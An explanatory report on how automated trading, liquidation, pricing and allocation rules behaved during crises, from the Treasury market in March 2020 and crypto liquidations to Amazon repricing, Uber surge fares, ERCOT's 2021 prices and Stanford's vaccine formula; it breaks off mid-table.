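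When many firms follow the rule at once, they all post smaller quotes, so each sale moves the price further, and the larger moves lead every firm to cut its quotes again. Fleming and Ruela describe a spiral of this kind between volatility and illiquidity. Circuit breakers may have made it worse by halting futures trading while Treasuries continued to trade. The agencies' staff reported that this hampered firms that hedge between the two markets at high speed. A program that buys a bond and sells a future a moment later cannot safely quote for the bond when the futures market is shut.

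People did not reliably fill the gap. Some dealers raised their risk limits quickly, but others were unable or unwilling to. The Financial Stability Board found that bank dealers traded somewhat more, but not enough to offset the selling, and that other liquidity providers did not do enough either. The national authorities it surveyed most often blamed the dealers' behaviour on uncertainty about the pandemic, and also cited one-sided flows and the dealers' internal risk management. Conditions improved after 24 March, by which time the Federal Reserve was buying Treasuries on a huge scale, with purchases of $775 billion in the second half of the month.

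Automated liquidity seems to stay in a panic as long as firms can hedge and the risk fits within their limits, which depends on the crisis. Brookings' *How Did COVID-19 Disrupt the Market for U.S. Treasury Debt* takes the common view that high-speed algorithmic traders "tend to evaporate" in turbulent conditions and that human traders are the backstop. "Evaporate" is too strong for March 2020, at least in futures. The roles were reversed in March 2023, after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when trading firms increased their activity in Treasuries while dealers pulled back, according to a US Treasury official quoted in Risk.net's *PTFs piled into US Treasuries during SVB collapse*.

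### How one forced sale triggers the next

A trader with borrowed money may have to sell into a falling market, whereas a market maker can leave it. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000, which is leverage of ten. A 10 per cent fall in price would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position at a fall of 9 per cent, while a little of the trader's money is left. The exchange's software carries out this forced liquidation automatically.

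Suppose three traders each hold 100 coins on these terms, bought at $100, $97 and $94 respectively. The order book is thin, so each coin sold lowers the price by three cents. Bad news takes the price from $100 to $91.

| Trader bought at | Forced sale starts at | Price during the sale | Sale brings in | Trader owes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $91.00 | $91 to $88 | $8,950 | $9,000 | $50 |
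| $97 | $88.27 | $88 to $85 | $8,650 | $8,730 | $80 |
| $94 | $85.54 | $85 to $82 | $8,350 | $8,460 | $110 |

The news lowered the price by $9, and the forced sales lowered it by another $9. Each sale pushed the price low enough to trigger the next. All three traders lost everything they had put up, and someone else has to cover the remaining $240. The shortfalls grow with each row of the table because each sale starts further below its intended price.

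Suppose there are many small positions instead of three large ones, the software must sell d coins for each dollar the price falls, and each coin sold lowers the price by m dollars. A first fall of F dollars then causes a second of dmF, a third of (dm)²F, and so on. If dm is below one, the total fall is F / (1 − dm). In the example, d is about 37 and m is 0.03, so dm is about 1.1 and the price keeps falling until the leveraged positions run out or new buyers arrive. If the order book were three times as deep, dm would be 0.37 and the total fall would be only 1.6 times the first one. Market makers who cut their quotes by two-thirds can therefore turn a limited fall into a cascade, even if borrowing has not increased.

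### MakerDAO's auctions, 12 March 2020

MakerDAO is a lending system run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. A borrower locks ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar. If the ether loses too much value, a program auctions it for Dai. Most bidders are bots, known as keepers.

*Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) describes an auction in two phases. Bids first rise until one covers the debt and a penalty. Bidders then compete by accepting less ether for that sum, and the borrower gets back the rest. Suppose a vault holds $150 of ether against a debt and penalty of 113 Dai. If several bots compete, the winner pays 113 Dai for slightly more than $113 of ether, and the borrower recovers almost $37. If only one bot bids, and it bids zero, it gets all $150 of ether for free.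 The borrower loses the $37, and MakerDAO has no collateral left to back the Dai it lent.

On 12 March the price of ether fell by more than 40 per cent. Every bid is a transaction on Ethereum, and the computers that run the network have an incentive to process the transactions with the highest fees first. Fees rose sharply in the panic, and many keepers could not get their bids through. The few that did could win auctions with bids of zero. Almost 4,000 auctions began that day, worth about $10.4 million in total. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) estimates that bidders took about $8 million of ether for practically nothing, and *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) estimates liquidators' profits for the whole of March at $13.13 million.

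Keepers faced another problem besides fees. *StableSims* (2022) explains that the rules at the time required a keeper to own enough Dai to cover its bid and to leave it locked up while the auction ran. Dai was scarce that day because borrowers were buying it to repay their loans before the program seized their ether. A revised version of *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019) reports that they paid premiums of about 10 per cent. The crash therefore made it harder to pay for a bid just as it produced thousands of auctions.

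*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) treats the episode as an attack in which someone deliberately clogged the network with worthless low-fee transactions, then placed the zero bids. The other studies describe congestion during a market panic but don't call it deliberate. Both may be true, since a crash of that size also brings genuine traffic. In either case, the auction program accepted a bid of zero for an asset with a known market price, because it had no minimum price and treated a lack of rival bids as if nobody would pay more.

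Trading firms in the Treasury market cut back because quoting had become too risky, whereas many of MakerDAO's keepers wanted to bid on nearly free ether and could not, so higher rewards for bidders would not have helped much. MakerDAO lengthened its auctions to six hours, which gave delayed bids time to arrive. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) recounts that MakerDAO also sold new tokens to cover its shortfall and began to accept USDC, a token backed by dollars. A later redesign let keepers bid with money borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, and kept sale prices close to the market price.

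### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

By 2025 the largest forced liquidations took place in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Traders who bet on a rise (longs) and traders who bet on a fall (shorts) hold matching contracts, so one side's loss is the other side's gain. Chitra notes that some exchanges allow leverage of up to 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for share index futures in Chicago. At 125 times, a price move of 0.8 per cent against a trader wipes out their stake.

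On 10 October, President Trump announced tariffs of 100 per cent on Chinese imports, and crypto prices plunged. The data company CoinGecko reports that exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions over 10 and 11 October, nine times the previous record for a single day. Amberdata's *How 3.21b Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives a lower figure of $9.89 billion over 14 hours, about 70 per cent of it within 40 minutes. The true total is uncertain because large exchanges such as Binance do not publish account-level records. On either count, exchanges closed positions too fast for most people to add collateral. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, from the investor newsletter insights4vc, estimates that 87 per cent of the liquidated positions were longs and says that market makers withdrew, leaving almost no buyers.

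The tariffs were a real shock, but a price drop largely confined to Binance triggered some of the liquidations. USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to $0.67 on Binance. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, reports that it stayed within 0.3 per cent of a dollar on decentralised exchanges. Binance's software relied on Binance's own price, and *The Crypto Crash of October 2025*, by the consultancy FTI Consulting, concludes that the software closed positions that would have remained solvent if it had used prices from several exchanges. Comparing Binance's price with the price on one other exchange would have revealed the discrepancy.

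### Closing the winners' positions

When a forced sale brings in too little, as in the table above, the exchange first draws on an insurance fund. If the fund cannot cover the shortfall, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging. It picks traders on the winning side and closes some or all of their positions against the losers' at a price it sets, so they give up part of their gains. This adds no new sale to the order book, which helps to stop a cascade. But many of these traders are hedging. A firm that owns $10 million of bitcoin and has an equal short position loses nothing when bitcoin falls. If the exchange closes the short, the firm is exposed to any further fall and may sell its coins.

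A traditional clearing house can take days to settle such losses, using lawyers and dealing with members it knows. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) argues that crypto exchanges cannot wait that long. They trade around the clock with customers they often cannot identify, and if losses were left unsettled, customers would rush to withdraw. A public rule that takes effect immediately removes the incentive to rush.

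Nearly all exchanges use the same formula to choose which profitable positions to close. They multiply each trader's percentage profit by the trader's leverage, then close positions from the highest result down until they have covered the shortfall. The exchange BitMEX had introduced this formula by 2016, and Chitra estimates that exchanges using it handle well over 95 per cent of trading in perpetual futures.

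The best evidence on how auto-deleveraging worked comes from Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records. It closed $2.1 billion of positions between 21:16 and 21:27 UTC. Auto-deleveraging was meant as a single last resort, but Chitra and colleagues count about 16 rounds in those minutes. *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) examines the first sizeable batch in each of 18 markets. In those batches, Hyperliquid needed to remove only about 10 per cent of the short positions by value. It closed 12,333 positions completely, reduced another 45 and left the rest untouched. One trader could therefore have a whole position closed while another with almost the same score kept all of theirs.

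### Research on fairer rules

An exchange has to decide how much profit to take from winning accounts before it knows what prices its forced sales will fetch, so it can easily take too much. Chitra estimates that the losing accounts were about $100 million short in total, and that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from the winners than it needed. Chitra and colleagues tested algorithms that adjust the amount after each round, and the best one cut the excess to about $3 million. These figures are reconstructions from public data. Chitra revised an earlier version of the analysis after critics pointed out that the calculation should apply to traders' profits, not their collateral. The revision changed the size of the estimates but not their direction.

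Chitra also proves that no rule can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. Taking from the biggest winners restores solvency fastest, but they tend to pay the most fees. By late November 2025, the value of open contracts on Hyperliquid had fallen by nearly half, while Binance's had recovered. Some commentators blamed auto-deleveraging, though customers had other reasons to leave after such a crash.

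The exchange must also choose whose positions to cut. Suppose that traders A and B are both short, with $100 of their own money each. A's position is $100 and B's is $300, and the exchange must cut $100 in total. A's profit is 60 per cent and B's is 10 per cent. Each trader's score is profit times leverage, so A scores 0.6 (60 per cent times one) and B scores 0.3 (10 per cent times three).

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps |
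|---|---|---|
| Ranking by profit times leverage | $0 | $300 |
| Proportional: the same percentage cut for everyone | $75 | $225 |
| Intermediate | $88 | $212 |
| Water-filling: cut only the highest leverage | $100 | $200 |

The ranking closes the safer trader's position completely and leaves B's as it was, although a price rise of a third would bankrupt B. Water-filling, which *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) analyses as a way to minimise the exchange's risk, lowers the most leveraged accounts to a common ceiling. Schlegel and Mamageishvili describe a family of rules between the proportional one and water-filling. Each account's leverage ℓ, its position divided by its own money, becomes a new value ℓ′ such that

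e^(θℓ′) − 1 = λ(e^(θℓ) − 1)

θ is a negative number that the exchange fixes in advance, and λ is the common factor that makes the cuts add up to the required total. The rule approaches proportional cuts as θ approaches zero, and water-filling as θ becomes very negative. The intermediate row above uses θ = −1. These rules give the same result whether they are applied in one round or sixteen. They also don't depend on a trader's entry price, because otherwise traders could close and reopen a position to reset their recorded profit and improve their place in the queue.

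Schlegel and Mamageishvili then applied the rules to the batches of 10 October, with the same total cut in each market.

| Rule | Share of cuts borne by the hardest-hit 10% of positions, by value | Remaining positions that fell below required collateral within 24 hours | Peak uncovered loss, compared with water-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | 65.5% | 1.18% | $1.10 million more |
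| Proportional | 10.0% | 1.40% | $1.32 million more |
| Intermediate (θ = −1) | 32.8% | 0.56% | $0.16 million more |
| Water-filling | 54.9% | 0.54% | – |

The intermediate rule spread the cuts far more evenly than Hyperliquid did and also left less risk behind. The gain in fairness was larger, because possible losses were only about $1 million lower, which is small compared with the $535 million of positions that these batches removed. The replay assumes that traders did nothing afterwards and that prices would have followed the same path under every rule. Real traders would have reacted, especially those who had just lost a hedge.

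## What did pricing algorithms do when demand surged or supply failed?

Groceries on Amazon became more expensive in March 2020. A five-pound bag of Nishiki rice, which usually cost about $10, rose to $30 and peaked at $59.99 on 21 March, according to The Markup's *Why Am I Paying $60 for That Bag of Rice on Amazon.com?* An eight-pack of Barilla spaghetti went from about $10 to $49.25, and an eight-pack of Skippy peanut butter from $12.52 to $45. By late April the rice had fallen to about $20. Some increase was to be expected because people were stocking up. It is harder to tell how much of it came from software, which depends partly on how sellers on Amazon set their prices.

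### How repricing software works

Amazon and other merchants often sell the same product on Amazon's site. One seller's offer appears in the Buy Box, the part of the page with the purchase button. An Amazon algorithm chooses that offer, mainly on price but also on customer feedback. About four-fifths of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box, so merchants compete hard for it, and some subscribe to software that changes their prices automatically.

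A merchant picks a rule from a menu in the pricing software, such as "stay 1 per cent below the lowest rival offer" or "match Amazon's own price". Amazon supplies a nearly live feed of the 20 lowest prices for each product, and the software applies the rule whenever the feed changes. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tracked 1,641 best-selling products for about four months in 2014 and 2015. They identified 543 sellers whose prices followed a reference price, such as the lowest offer, so closely that they were very likely using software. Products with such sellers had more volatile prices than products without them.

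*Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild*, by Chen and Wilson, found that these sellers made up only 2.4 per cent of all sellers in its data but had offers on 51 per cent of the products. About 70 per cent of them kept their price within a dollar above the lowest price. The figures predate the pandemic by five years, so they are better evidence of how repricing works than of how common it was in 2020.

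Repricing software can also respond to the merchant's own stock. Amazon's algorithms penalise merchants who run out, so many sellers let their software raise prices steeply when stock is low to slow sales until the next delivery. CJ Rosenbaum, a lawyer for Amazon merchants, described this practice to Soper (2020), in *Amazon's crackdown on price-gouging of cleaning supplies made shortages worse*. Buyers can ordinarily go to another merchant when one runs low, but when demand for hand sanitizer surges nationwide, many merchants run low together and their programs all raise prices at about the same time.

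### When programs follow each other's prices

Repricing programs can also push prices up when there is no shortage. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies on Amazon each cost more than $1.7 million. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out that one seller set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the other's, and that the other seller set its own some hours later at 1.270589 times the first one's. Together the two steps raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, the price of a $135 book reaches $23.7 million in 51 days.

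The price peaked on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the second seller's price soon fell too. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, which would explain the 27 per cent margin.

If one program sets its price at *a* times its rival's, and the rival sets its price at *b* times the first program's, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. When *ab* is below one, prices fall until one program reaches its minimum. When *ab* is above one, prices rise until something stops them, and neither bookseller had set a maximum.

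A demand shock can make stable pricing rules unstable. Suppose three merchants sell the same soap. The first charges a fixed $10. The other two use software that charges 10 per cent more than the cheapest rival, so both charge $11 and stay there. Then a rush of buyers takes all of the first merchant's stock. The second merchant's cheapest rival is now the third, at $11, so the second merchant's price rises to $12.10, and the third's then rises to $13.31. Each further round adds 21 per cent, and after nine rounds the soap costs about $61. Amazon's rules at the time of the 2016 study allowed a price change every 20 minutes, so nine rounds would take three hours.

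The climb would stop if either program had a maximum price or if a new merchant entered with a fixed price. If each program instead charged a dollar more than the lowest offer, the price would rise by only $2 a round.

It is unknown whether anything like this happened to rice or sanitizer in 2020. Christo Wilson, who worked on the Amazon study, told The Markup that if a bottle of Purell costs $20 instead of $10, the higher price may reflect a shortage, or several programs may have raised their prices until each reached its ceiling. A figure like $59.99 looks more like a number that a person typed in, as a price or as a ceiling, than like the result of repeated multiplication, but that is only a guess.

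### What the price studies found

The first systematic check was U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Price gouging on Amazon during the Coronavirus outbreak* (2020), which covered surgical masks and hand sanitizer that the consumer group's staff found on Amazon on 27 February. Using price histories from the tracking service Keepa, they compared each product's 90-day average price with its prices after 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an emergency.

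More than half of the products had spiked to at least 50 per cent above their 90-day average price. Surgical masks peaked on average at 166 per cent above it. Products sold by Amazon itself rose less, but nearly one in six of them also spiked by at least 50 per cent. The 90-day average included the month after the emergency declaration, when prices were already high, so the true increases were larger. However, some spikes were brief, so they overstate what people typically paid. Average prices over the last 30 days were only about 18 per cent above the 90-day average.

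*Prime Gouging* (Harman, 2020), a September report for the consumer group Public Citizen, lists essential goods whose prices rose sharply between spring and August. Most of its percentages are 100 points too high because they give the new price as a percentage of the old one. For example, it lists a rise in the price of toilet paper from $6.89 to $36.39 as 528 per cent instead of 428 per cent. The table gives corrected figures for some of the products that Amazon sold itself.

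| Product | Amazon's price in 2020 | Comparison price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disposable face masks | $39.99 | About $4, similar masks before the pandemic | About 900% |
| Corn starch, 6.5 oz | $8.99 | $0.89, other retailers | 910% |
| Scott toilet paper, 8 rolls | $36.39 | $6.89, other retailers | 428% |
| Pillsbury flour, eight 5 lb bags | $80.35 | $18.88, other retailers | 326% |
| 100 nitrile gloves | $29.95 | $8.91, Amazon's earlier low | 236% |
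| Brawny paper towels, 8 rolls | $46.94 | $15.49, Amazon's recent low | 203% |
| Sparkle paper towels, 15 rolls | $42.45 | $20.99, Amazon in January 2020 | 102% |
| Woolite disinfectant spray | $13.04 | $6.99, Amazon's usual price | 87% |

The last two rows are the most convincing because they compare Amazon's price with its own normal price. A comparison with another shop also includes any premium Amazon charged before the pandemic. For example, a bag of rice from an outside seller cost $19.99, which was 541 per cent more than at other retailers but only 55 per cent more than outside sellers had charged on Amazon before the stay-at-home orders. A comparison with a recent low price also exaggerates the increase if the low was a brief discount. Harman chose the most notable cases, so the table cannot give an average for Amazon as a whole.

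Later figures suggest that the increases affected more than a few products and had not ended by the summer. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Analysis of 15 essential product categories shows how prices have risen* found that more than half of the oldest listings it examined had risen in price by 20 per cent or more in a year. CBS News quoted a retail analyst who faulted the group for looking only at Amazon in that study. A few months earlier, however, the group had compared retailers and found that prices for the same products had stayed largely unchanged at Walmart, Target and others. Large chains that mostly sell their own stock could evidently hold prices steady, though low prices do little for shoppers if the products are out of stock.

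### Software, human choice and empty shelves

Amazon responded to the first complaints in March 2020 by saying that outside merchants "set their own prices". It reported removing well over half a million offers and suspending more than 3,900 selling accounts in the United States. After Public Citizen's report, a spokesperson told VICE News that the ban on gouging also covered Amazon's own products. The company said its systems were designed to "meet or beat" its competitors' best price and that it worked quickly to fix errors.

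That reply is good evidence that software set Amazon's own prices, but it does not explain why any particular price was high. A system that matches the best available price may charge a very high one if cheaper rivals have sold out. Other retailers charged $6.89 for the toilet paper, but Harman's report does not show that they had any in stock while Amazon was charging $36.39.

A lawsuit by the US Federal Trade Commission offers another possible explanation. According to a federal court's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that Amazon's "anti-discounting algorithm" is never the first to lower a price and copies monitored rivals' price changes, up or down. If so, one monitored seller's increase could have raised Amazon's price even while Amazon had plenty of stock. But the case is about competition in general, and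 the allegation does not show that this happened to any product in 2020.

Sometimes the displayed price rose even though no seller had changed its price. On 14 April 2020 Amazon was selling a case of Amy's minestrone soup for its usual $38. By midday the next day Amazon had sold out, and the only remaining offer, from an outside merchant, was $60. The Markup did not report whether that merchant had raised its price. If it had been charging $60 all along, a price tracker that records the lowest offer would show a 58 per cent jump.

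Human choice is easiest to see among merchants who began selling masks after the shortage started, since someone had to decide to buy and list them. *Seller reputation and price gouging* (Cabral and Xu, 2021) compared these new sellers with continuing sellers, which had sold the same product on Amazon before the pandemic. It tested the economist George Akerlof's idea that sellers with a reputation to protect take less advantage of a shortage because customers may punish them later.

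Cabral and Xu found that from mid-January to March 2020, third-party sellers on Amazon charged on average 2.4 times Amazon's 2019 price for 3M masks. When Amazon was out of stock, new sellers raised their prices by 178 per cent and continuing sellers by 56.7 per cent. The results were similar for Purell hand sanitizer and with other measures of scarcity. The smaller increase among continuing sellers suggests that reputation restrained prices, but far from completely.

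The gap between new and continuing sellers may have other explanations. New sellers may have bought their masks after wholesale prices rose, while continuing sellers still had cheaper stock. People who enter a market during a panic may also be unusually willing to charge high prices, whatever their reputation. The comparison does not separate sellers who used pricing software from those who set prices by hand, so it cannot show which group raised prices more. A careful seller might have used the same software as other sellers but set a lower maximum price.

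The order in which sellers ran out helps explain why prices rose so fast. Cabral and Xu report that Amazon was out of stock most of the time from the second half of February, and that existing sellers ran out in early March. That briefly left almost only the new sellers, who charged the most. They soon stopped selling too, mostly because of Amazon's crackdown.

None of these studies had access to the pricing records of Amazon or its merchants, which could show what triggered each increase. A court case may make some of those records public. In January 2026 Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, refused to dismiss a proposed class action over Amazon's prices between January 2020 and October 2022 (Stempel, 2026, *Amazon must face price gouging lawsuit, US judge rules*). The customers accuse Amazon of inflating its own prices and of failing to stop its sellers from doing the same. They allege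 increases of 233 per cent on Aleve painkillers and 1,800 per cent on some face masks. Lasnik found it plausible that shortages and health rules had left people with no meaningful choice but to buy from Amazon, but he did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### Honest sellers who withdrew

Amazon also used software to enforce its pricing policy, which seems to have led merchants to withdraw some goods that were selling at normal prices. In March and April 2020 it sent merchants automated warnings about possible violations and threatened to suspend their accounts. The warnings did not include a price that Amazon would accept. One merchant told Soper that she had withdrawn about 100 items, including hand sanitizer and toilet paper, although she had not raised the price of most of them that year. Another merchant, who sold thousands of products, received two warnings that did not list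 the products involved. When he phoned, an Amazon support employee identified several, including toilet paper and a body wipe, but would not tell him how much he could charge, so he stopped selling the products likely to cause trouble.

Merchants had good reason to be cautious. Suppose a merchant earns $2 on each bottle of sanitizer and expects to sell 500, for a profit of $1,000. If a suspension would cost $50,000 in lost sales of everything else, even a 3 per cent chance of one outweighs that profit, because the expected loss is $1,500. Merchants said getting an account back could take weeks or months. State laws also set no clear limit, since some capped increases at a figure such as 10 per cent and others banned "unconscionable" prices. A merchant on Amazon charges one price nationwide without knowing where the next buyer lives.

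The size of the effect is unknown. Chris McCabe, a former Amazon employee who advises merchants, heard from hundreds of them and advised dozens to stop selling certain products. Rosenbaum said that dozens of clients had avoided products in high demand. Both earn their living from merchants in dispute with Amazon, and disrupted supply chains were also causing shortages. Amazon replied that it was targeting "clearly egregious" price increases and would investigate any mistakes sellers reported.

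The crackdown also removed real gouging, such as an offer of two bottles of Purell for $400. But enforcement software that counts only removed offers can't record when an honest merchant leaves, so it would not count the merchant with the 100 withdrawn items as a loss.

### Surge pricing in Sydney and London

When riders outnumber drivers in an area, Uber's software multiplies the normal fare within minutes. At a multiplier of 2.1, a £10 trip costs £21. The higher fare is meant to attract more drivers and put off riders who can wait.

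Chen and Wilson studied how Uber's surge pricing worked in 2015 by running 43 simulated copies of its app across central Manhattan and then San Francisco, for about two weeks in each city. They recorded the available cars, fares and waiting times. Uber divided each city into fixed areas and recalculated each area's surge multiplier every five minutes, apparently from supply and demand there over the previous five minutes. Sixty per cent of surges lasted ten minutes or less.

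Surge pricing reduced demand. When the multiplier in one area was at least 0.2 higher than everywhere else, bookings there fell by 7 per cent on average. However, drivers were 13 per cent less likely to drive into the area than when all the multipliers were equal, and the number who left it rose by 14 per cent. The findings on drivers contradict Uber's own research. But they cover only drivers who were already working, on ordinary days in two cities, so they do not rule out that high fares bring more people out to drive.

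Uber relied on that argument on 15 December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney and people rushed to leave the area. CNNMoney (2014) reported that fares rose to four times the earlier price. Riders faced a minimum fare of A$100 (about US$82 at the time) during the first hours of the siege, according to SFist (2014). Uber's Sydney office posted on Twitter that fares had increased "to encourage more drivers to come online". After a public outcry, Uber offered free rides and refunds of up to A$200.

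The software started the Sydney surge, but people at Uber knew about the siege and defended the fares before reversing them. Uber later apologised and said that not stopping the surge immediately was "the wrong decision" (Snopes, 2017).

Just after 10 p.m. on 3 June 2017, three men began attacking people on and near London Bridge. Fares rose automatically as people tried to get away. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) quotes a rider who complained on Twitter that the multiplier was 2.1. This time Uber's staff switched the surge off without defending it first.

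| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 10:00 p.m. | The attack begins |
| 10:28 p.m. | London's police post a first notice on Twitter |
| 10:37 p.m. | An ambulance service account warns people to avoid the area |
| 10:50 p.m. | Uber switches off surge pricing around London Bridge |
| 11:40 p.m. | Uber has switched it off across central London |

The last two times come from Uber, in the BBC's *Uber has refunded passengers after London Bridge terror attack*. Uber told Snopes that it had acted before the first police statement. It did act before the statement on the police website, which appeared at 3:58 a.m., but 22 minutes after the police had posted on Twitter. HuffPost reported that fares seemed to stay high for up to two hours. This roughly fits Uber's timeline for riders elsewhere in central London, who could have paid surge fares until about an hour and forty minutes after the attack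 began.

Uber made all rides from the affected area free and refunded them automatically. The refunds compensated people who had taken a ride but could not help anyone who had seen a doubled fare and decided to walk.

If Uber still updated its multipliers every five minutes, the software recalculated fares around London Bridge about nine times before anyone switched surge pricing off. It set fares from ride requests and available cars, which look much the same after a terrorist attack as after a concert. Uber had already switched surge pricing off by hand after attacks in Westminster and Manchester earlier that year. International Business Times describes more surge fares and promised refunds after the Parsons Green station bombing that September, so Uber still depended on its staff to learn of an emergency and switch surge pricing off.

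### Texas, February 2021

Uber's staff overrode a formula to bring prices down. In Texas a regulator overrode one to push them up.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. Every few minutes its software selects the cheapest offers from power stations that will meet demand, and the most expensive offer it needs sets the price. The wholesale price averaged about $26 per megawatt-hour in 2020. Texas mostly pays power stations for the electricity they sell and not for standing ready, so a station that runs only a few days a year needs very high prices on those days. ERCOT's software therefore adds a scarcity payment when spare capacity runs low. In simplified form, the payment is

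(V − c) × P

where c is the cost of one more megawatt-hour, V is the value that the rules assign to a megawatt-hour that customers do not get, and P is the estimated probability of running short. In February 2021, V was $9,000, which was also the price cap. With c at $50 and P at 10 per cent, the payment is $895 and the total price $945. Once reserves fell to 2,000 megawatts, the formula set P to 100 per cent and the price reached $9,000.

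In the early hours of 15 February, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies across the state. ERCOT ordered local utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Because disconnected customers use no electricity, the software registered lower demand and calculated that scarcity had eased. At times the price fell to about $1,200 while millions of people had no heating.

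The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, met that day and ordered it to correct this, reasoning that scarcity is at its maximum when customers are losing power and the price should be too. ERCOT then held the price at about $9,000. This fit the market's design, but frozen equipment and gas shortages kept many power stations from producing more at any price.

The ordered power cuts ended shortly before midnight on 17 February, but ERCOT kept the price at the cap until the morning of 19 February, about 33 hours longer. Its managers said they feared that a lower price would bring large industrial users back too soon and cause new cuts. Potomac Economics, the market's independent monitor, argued that the reason for the pricing order had ended with the cuts, and estimated that the delay had added about $16 billion to charges. Many companies both bought and sold power in those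 hours, so net losses were considerably smaller. The commission later declined to change the prices, and in 2024 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the commission had not exceeded its authority in issuing the order.

Most households had fixed rates, so their suppliers took the first losses. Brazos Electric, a cooperative that supplied power to smaller cooperatives, filed for bankruptcy on 1 March after receiving bills of about $2 billion. Griddy instead charged about 29,000 households the wholesale price plus $9.99 a month, and billed their payment cards automatically. This was often cheap in normal weather. But at $9,000 per megawatt-hour, or $9 per kilowatt-hour, a home that used 50 kilowatt-hours on a cold day owed $450, compared with about $6 at a typical fixed rate of 12 cents.

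Before the worst of the storm, Griddy urged its customers to switch to another supplier, but many could not find one that would take them in time. Some received bills of several thousand dollars for a few days of electricity. The billing software worked correctly throughout, charging each household the price ERCOT published for the electricity it used. It had no spending limit at which it would stop charging and prompt the customer for a decision.

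ERCOT removed Griddy from the market on 26 February for not paying what it owed, and Griddy filed for bankruptcy in March. Under a settlement with the Texas attorney general, Griddy released about 24,000 former customers from $29.1 million in unpaid bills. Customers whose cards Griddy had already charged had to file claims in the bankruptcy.

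## What happened when formulas allocated scarce goods?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rules ranked hospital staff for vaccination and divided billions of dollars in relief money among hospitals. Neither the first vaccine doses nor the relief money was for sale, so a rule had to determine who got how much, as auto-deleveraging determines which traders bear losses on a crypto exchange. Other rules determined which goods shops would reorder and which could enter a warehouse.

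### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, used a formula to choose the first 5,000 staff to vaccinate. It had about 1,300 residents, doctors in training who do much of the daily work on the wards. Only seven were on the list, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020), although Stanford had asked residents that week to volunteer for intensive care. In a letter quoted in BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020), the chief residents complained that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

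The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, and higher scores came first. A slide that Stanford confirmed as genuine shows these inputs:

- **Age:** extra points for staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under.
- **Infections:** how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job and department.
- **Positive tests:** the percentage of tests in that job and department that came back positive.
- **Testing volume:** the job's share of all the COVID-19 tests that Stanford had collected.
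- **State guidelines:** the California health department's advice on priority.

Residents scored badly on age because most doctors are over 25 but decades short of 65 when they leave medical school. They also rotate between units, so they had no fixed "location" to enter. They received zero points for location, according to a chief resident's email described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020).

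Suppose a simpler formula gives up to one point for age and up to one for infections in the person's unit. A 68-year-old specialist who now sees patients by video scores 1 for age and perhaps 0.4 for the unit, a total of 1.4. A 29-year-old resident on the COVID-19 ward scores 0 for age and 0 for the unit, because the resident's location is missing from the data. Filling in the location would raise the resident's total to 1, still below the specialist's.

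Stanford's explanation stressed age. Mary Leonard, who chaired its paediatrics department, wrote that the formula had placed most residents and fellows (doctors training in a speciality) within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not noticed that almost none were within the first 5,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The residents' scores were therefore low but not at the very bottom, and without the formula's exact weights, it is hard to say how much of this came from age and how much from the blank field.

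The job scores also failed to reflect how the pandemic had changed doctors' work. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, quote the epidemiologist Andrew Beam on the difference between a theoretical population and the people a formula ranks. Before the pandemic, a doctor's department was a fair guide to how many patients the doctor met, but by December 2020 some doctors in busy departments saw patients only on a screen.

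People also disagreed about the formula's goal. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford's chief medical officer, pointed out that a formula aimed at severe illness will favour older staff, while one aimed at exposure will favour those who treat COVID-19 patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, thought Stanford had given too much weight to severe illness. The figures below are invented and assume a vaccine that always works.

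| Staff member | Chance of infection | Chance of death if infected | Infections prevented per 10,000 doses | Deaths prevented per 10,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, 68, working from home | 1% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
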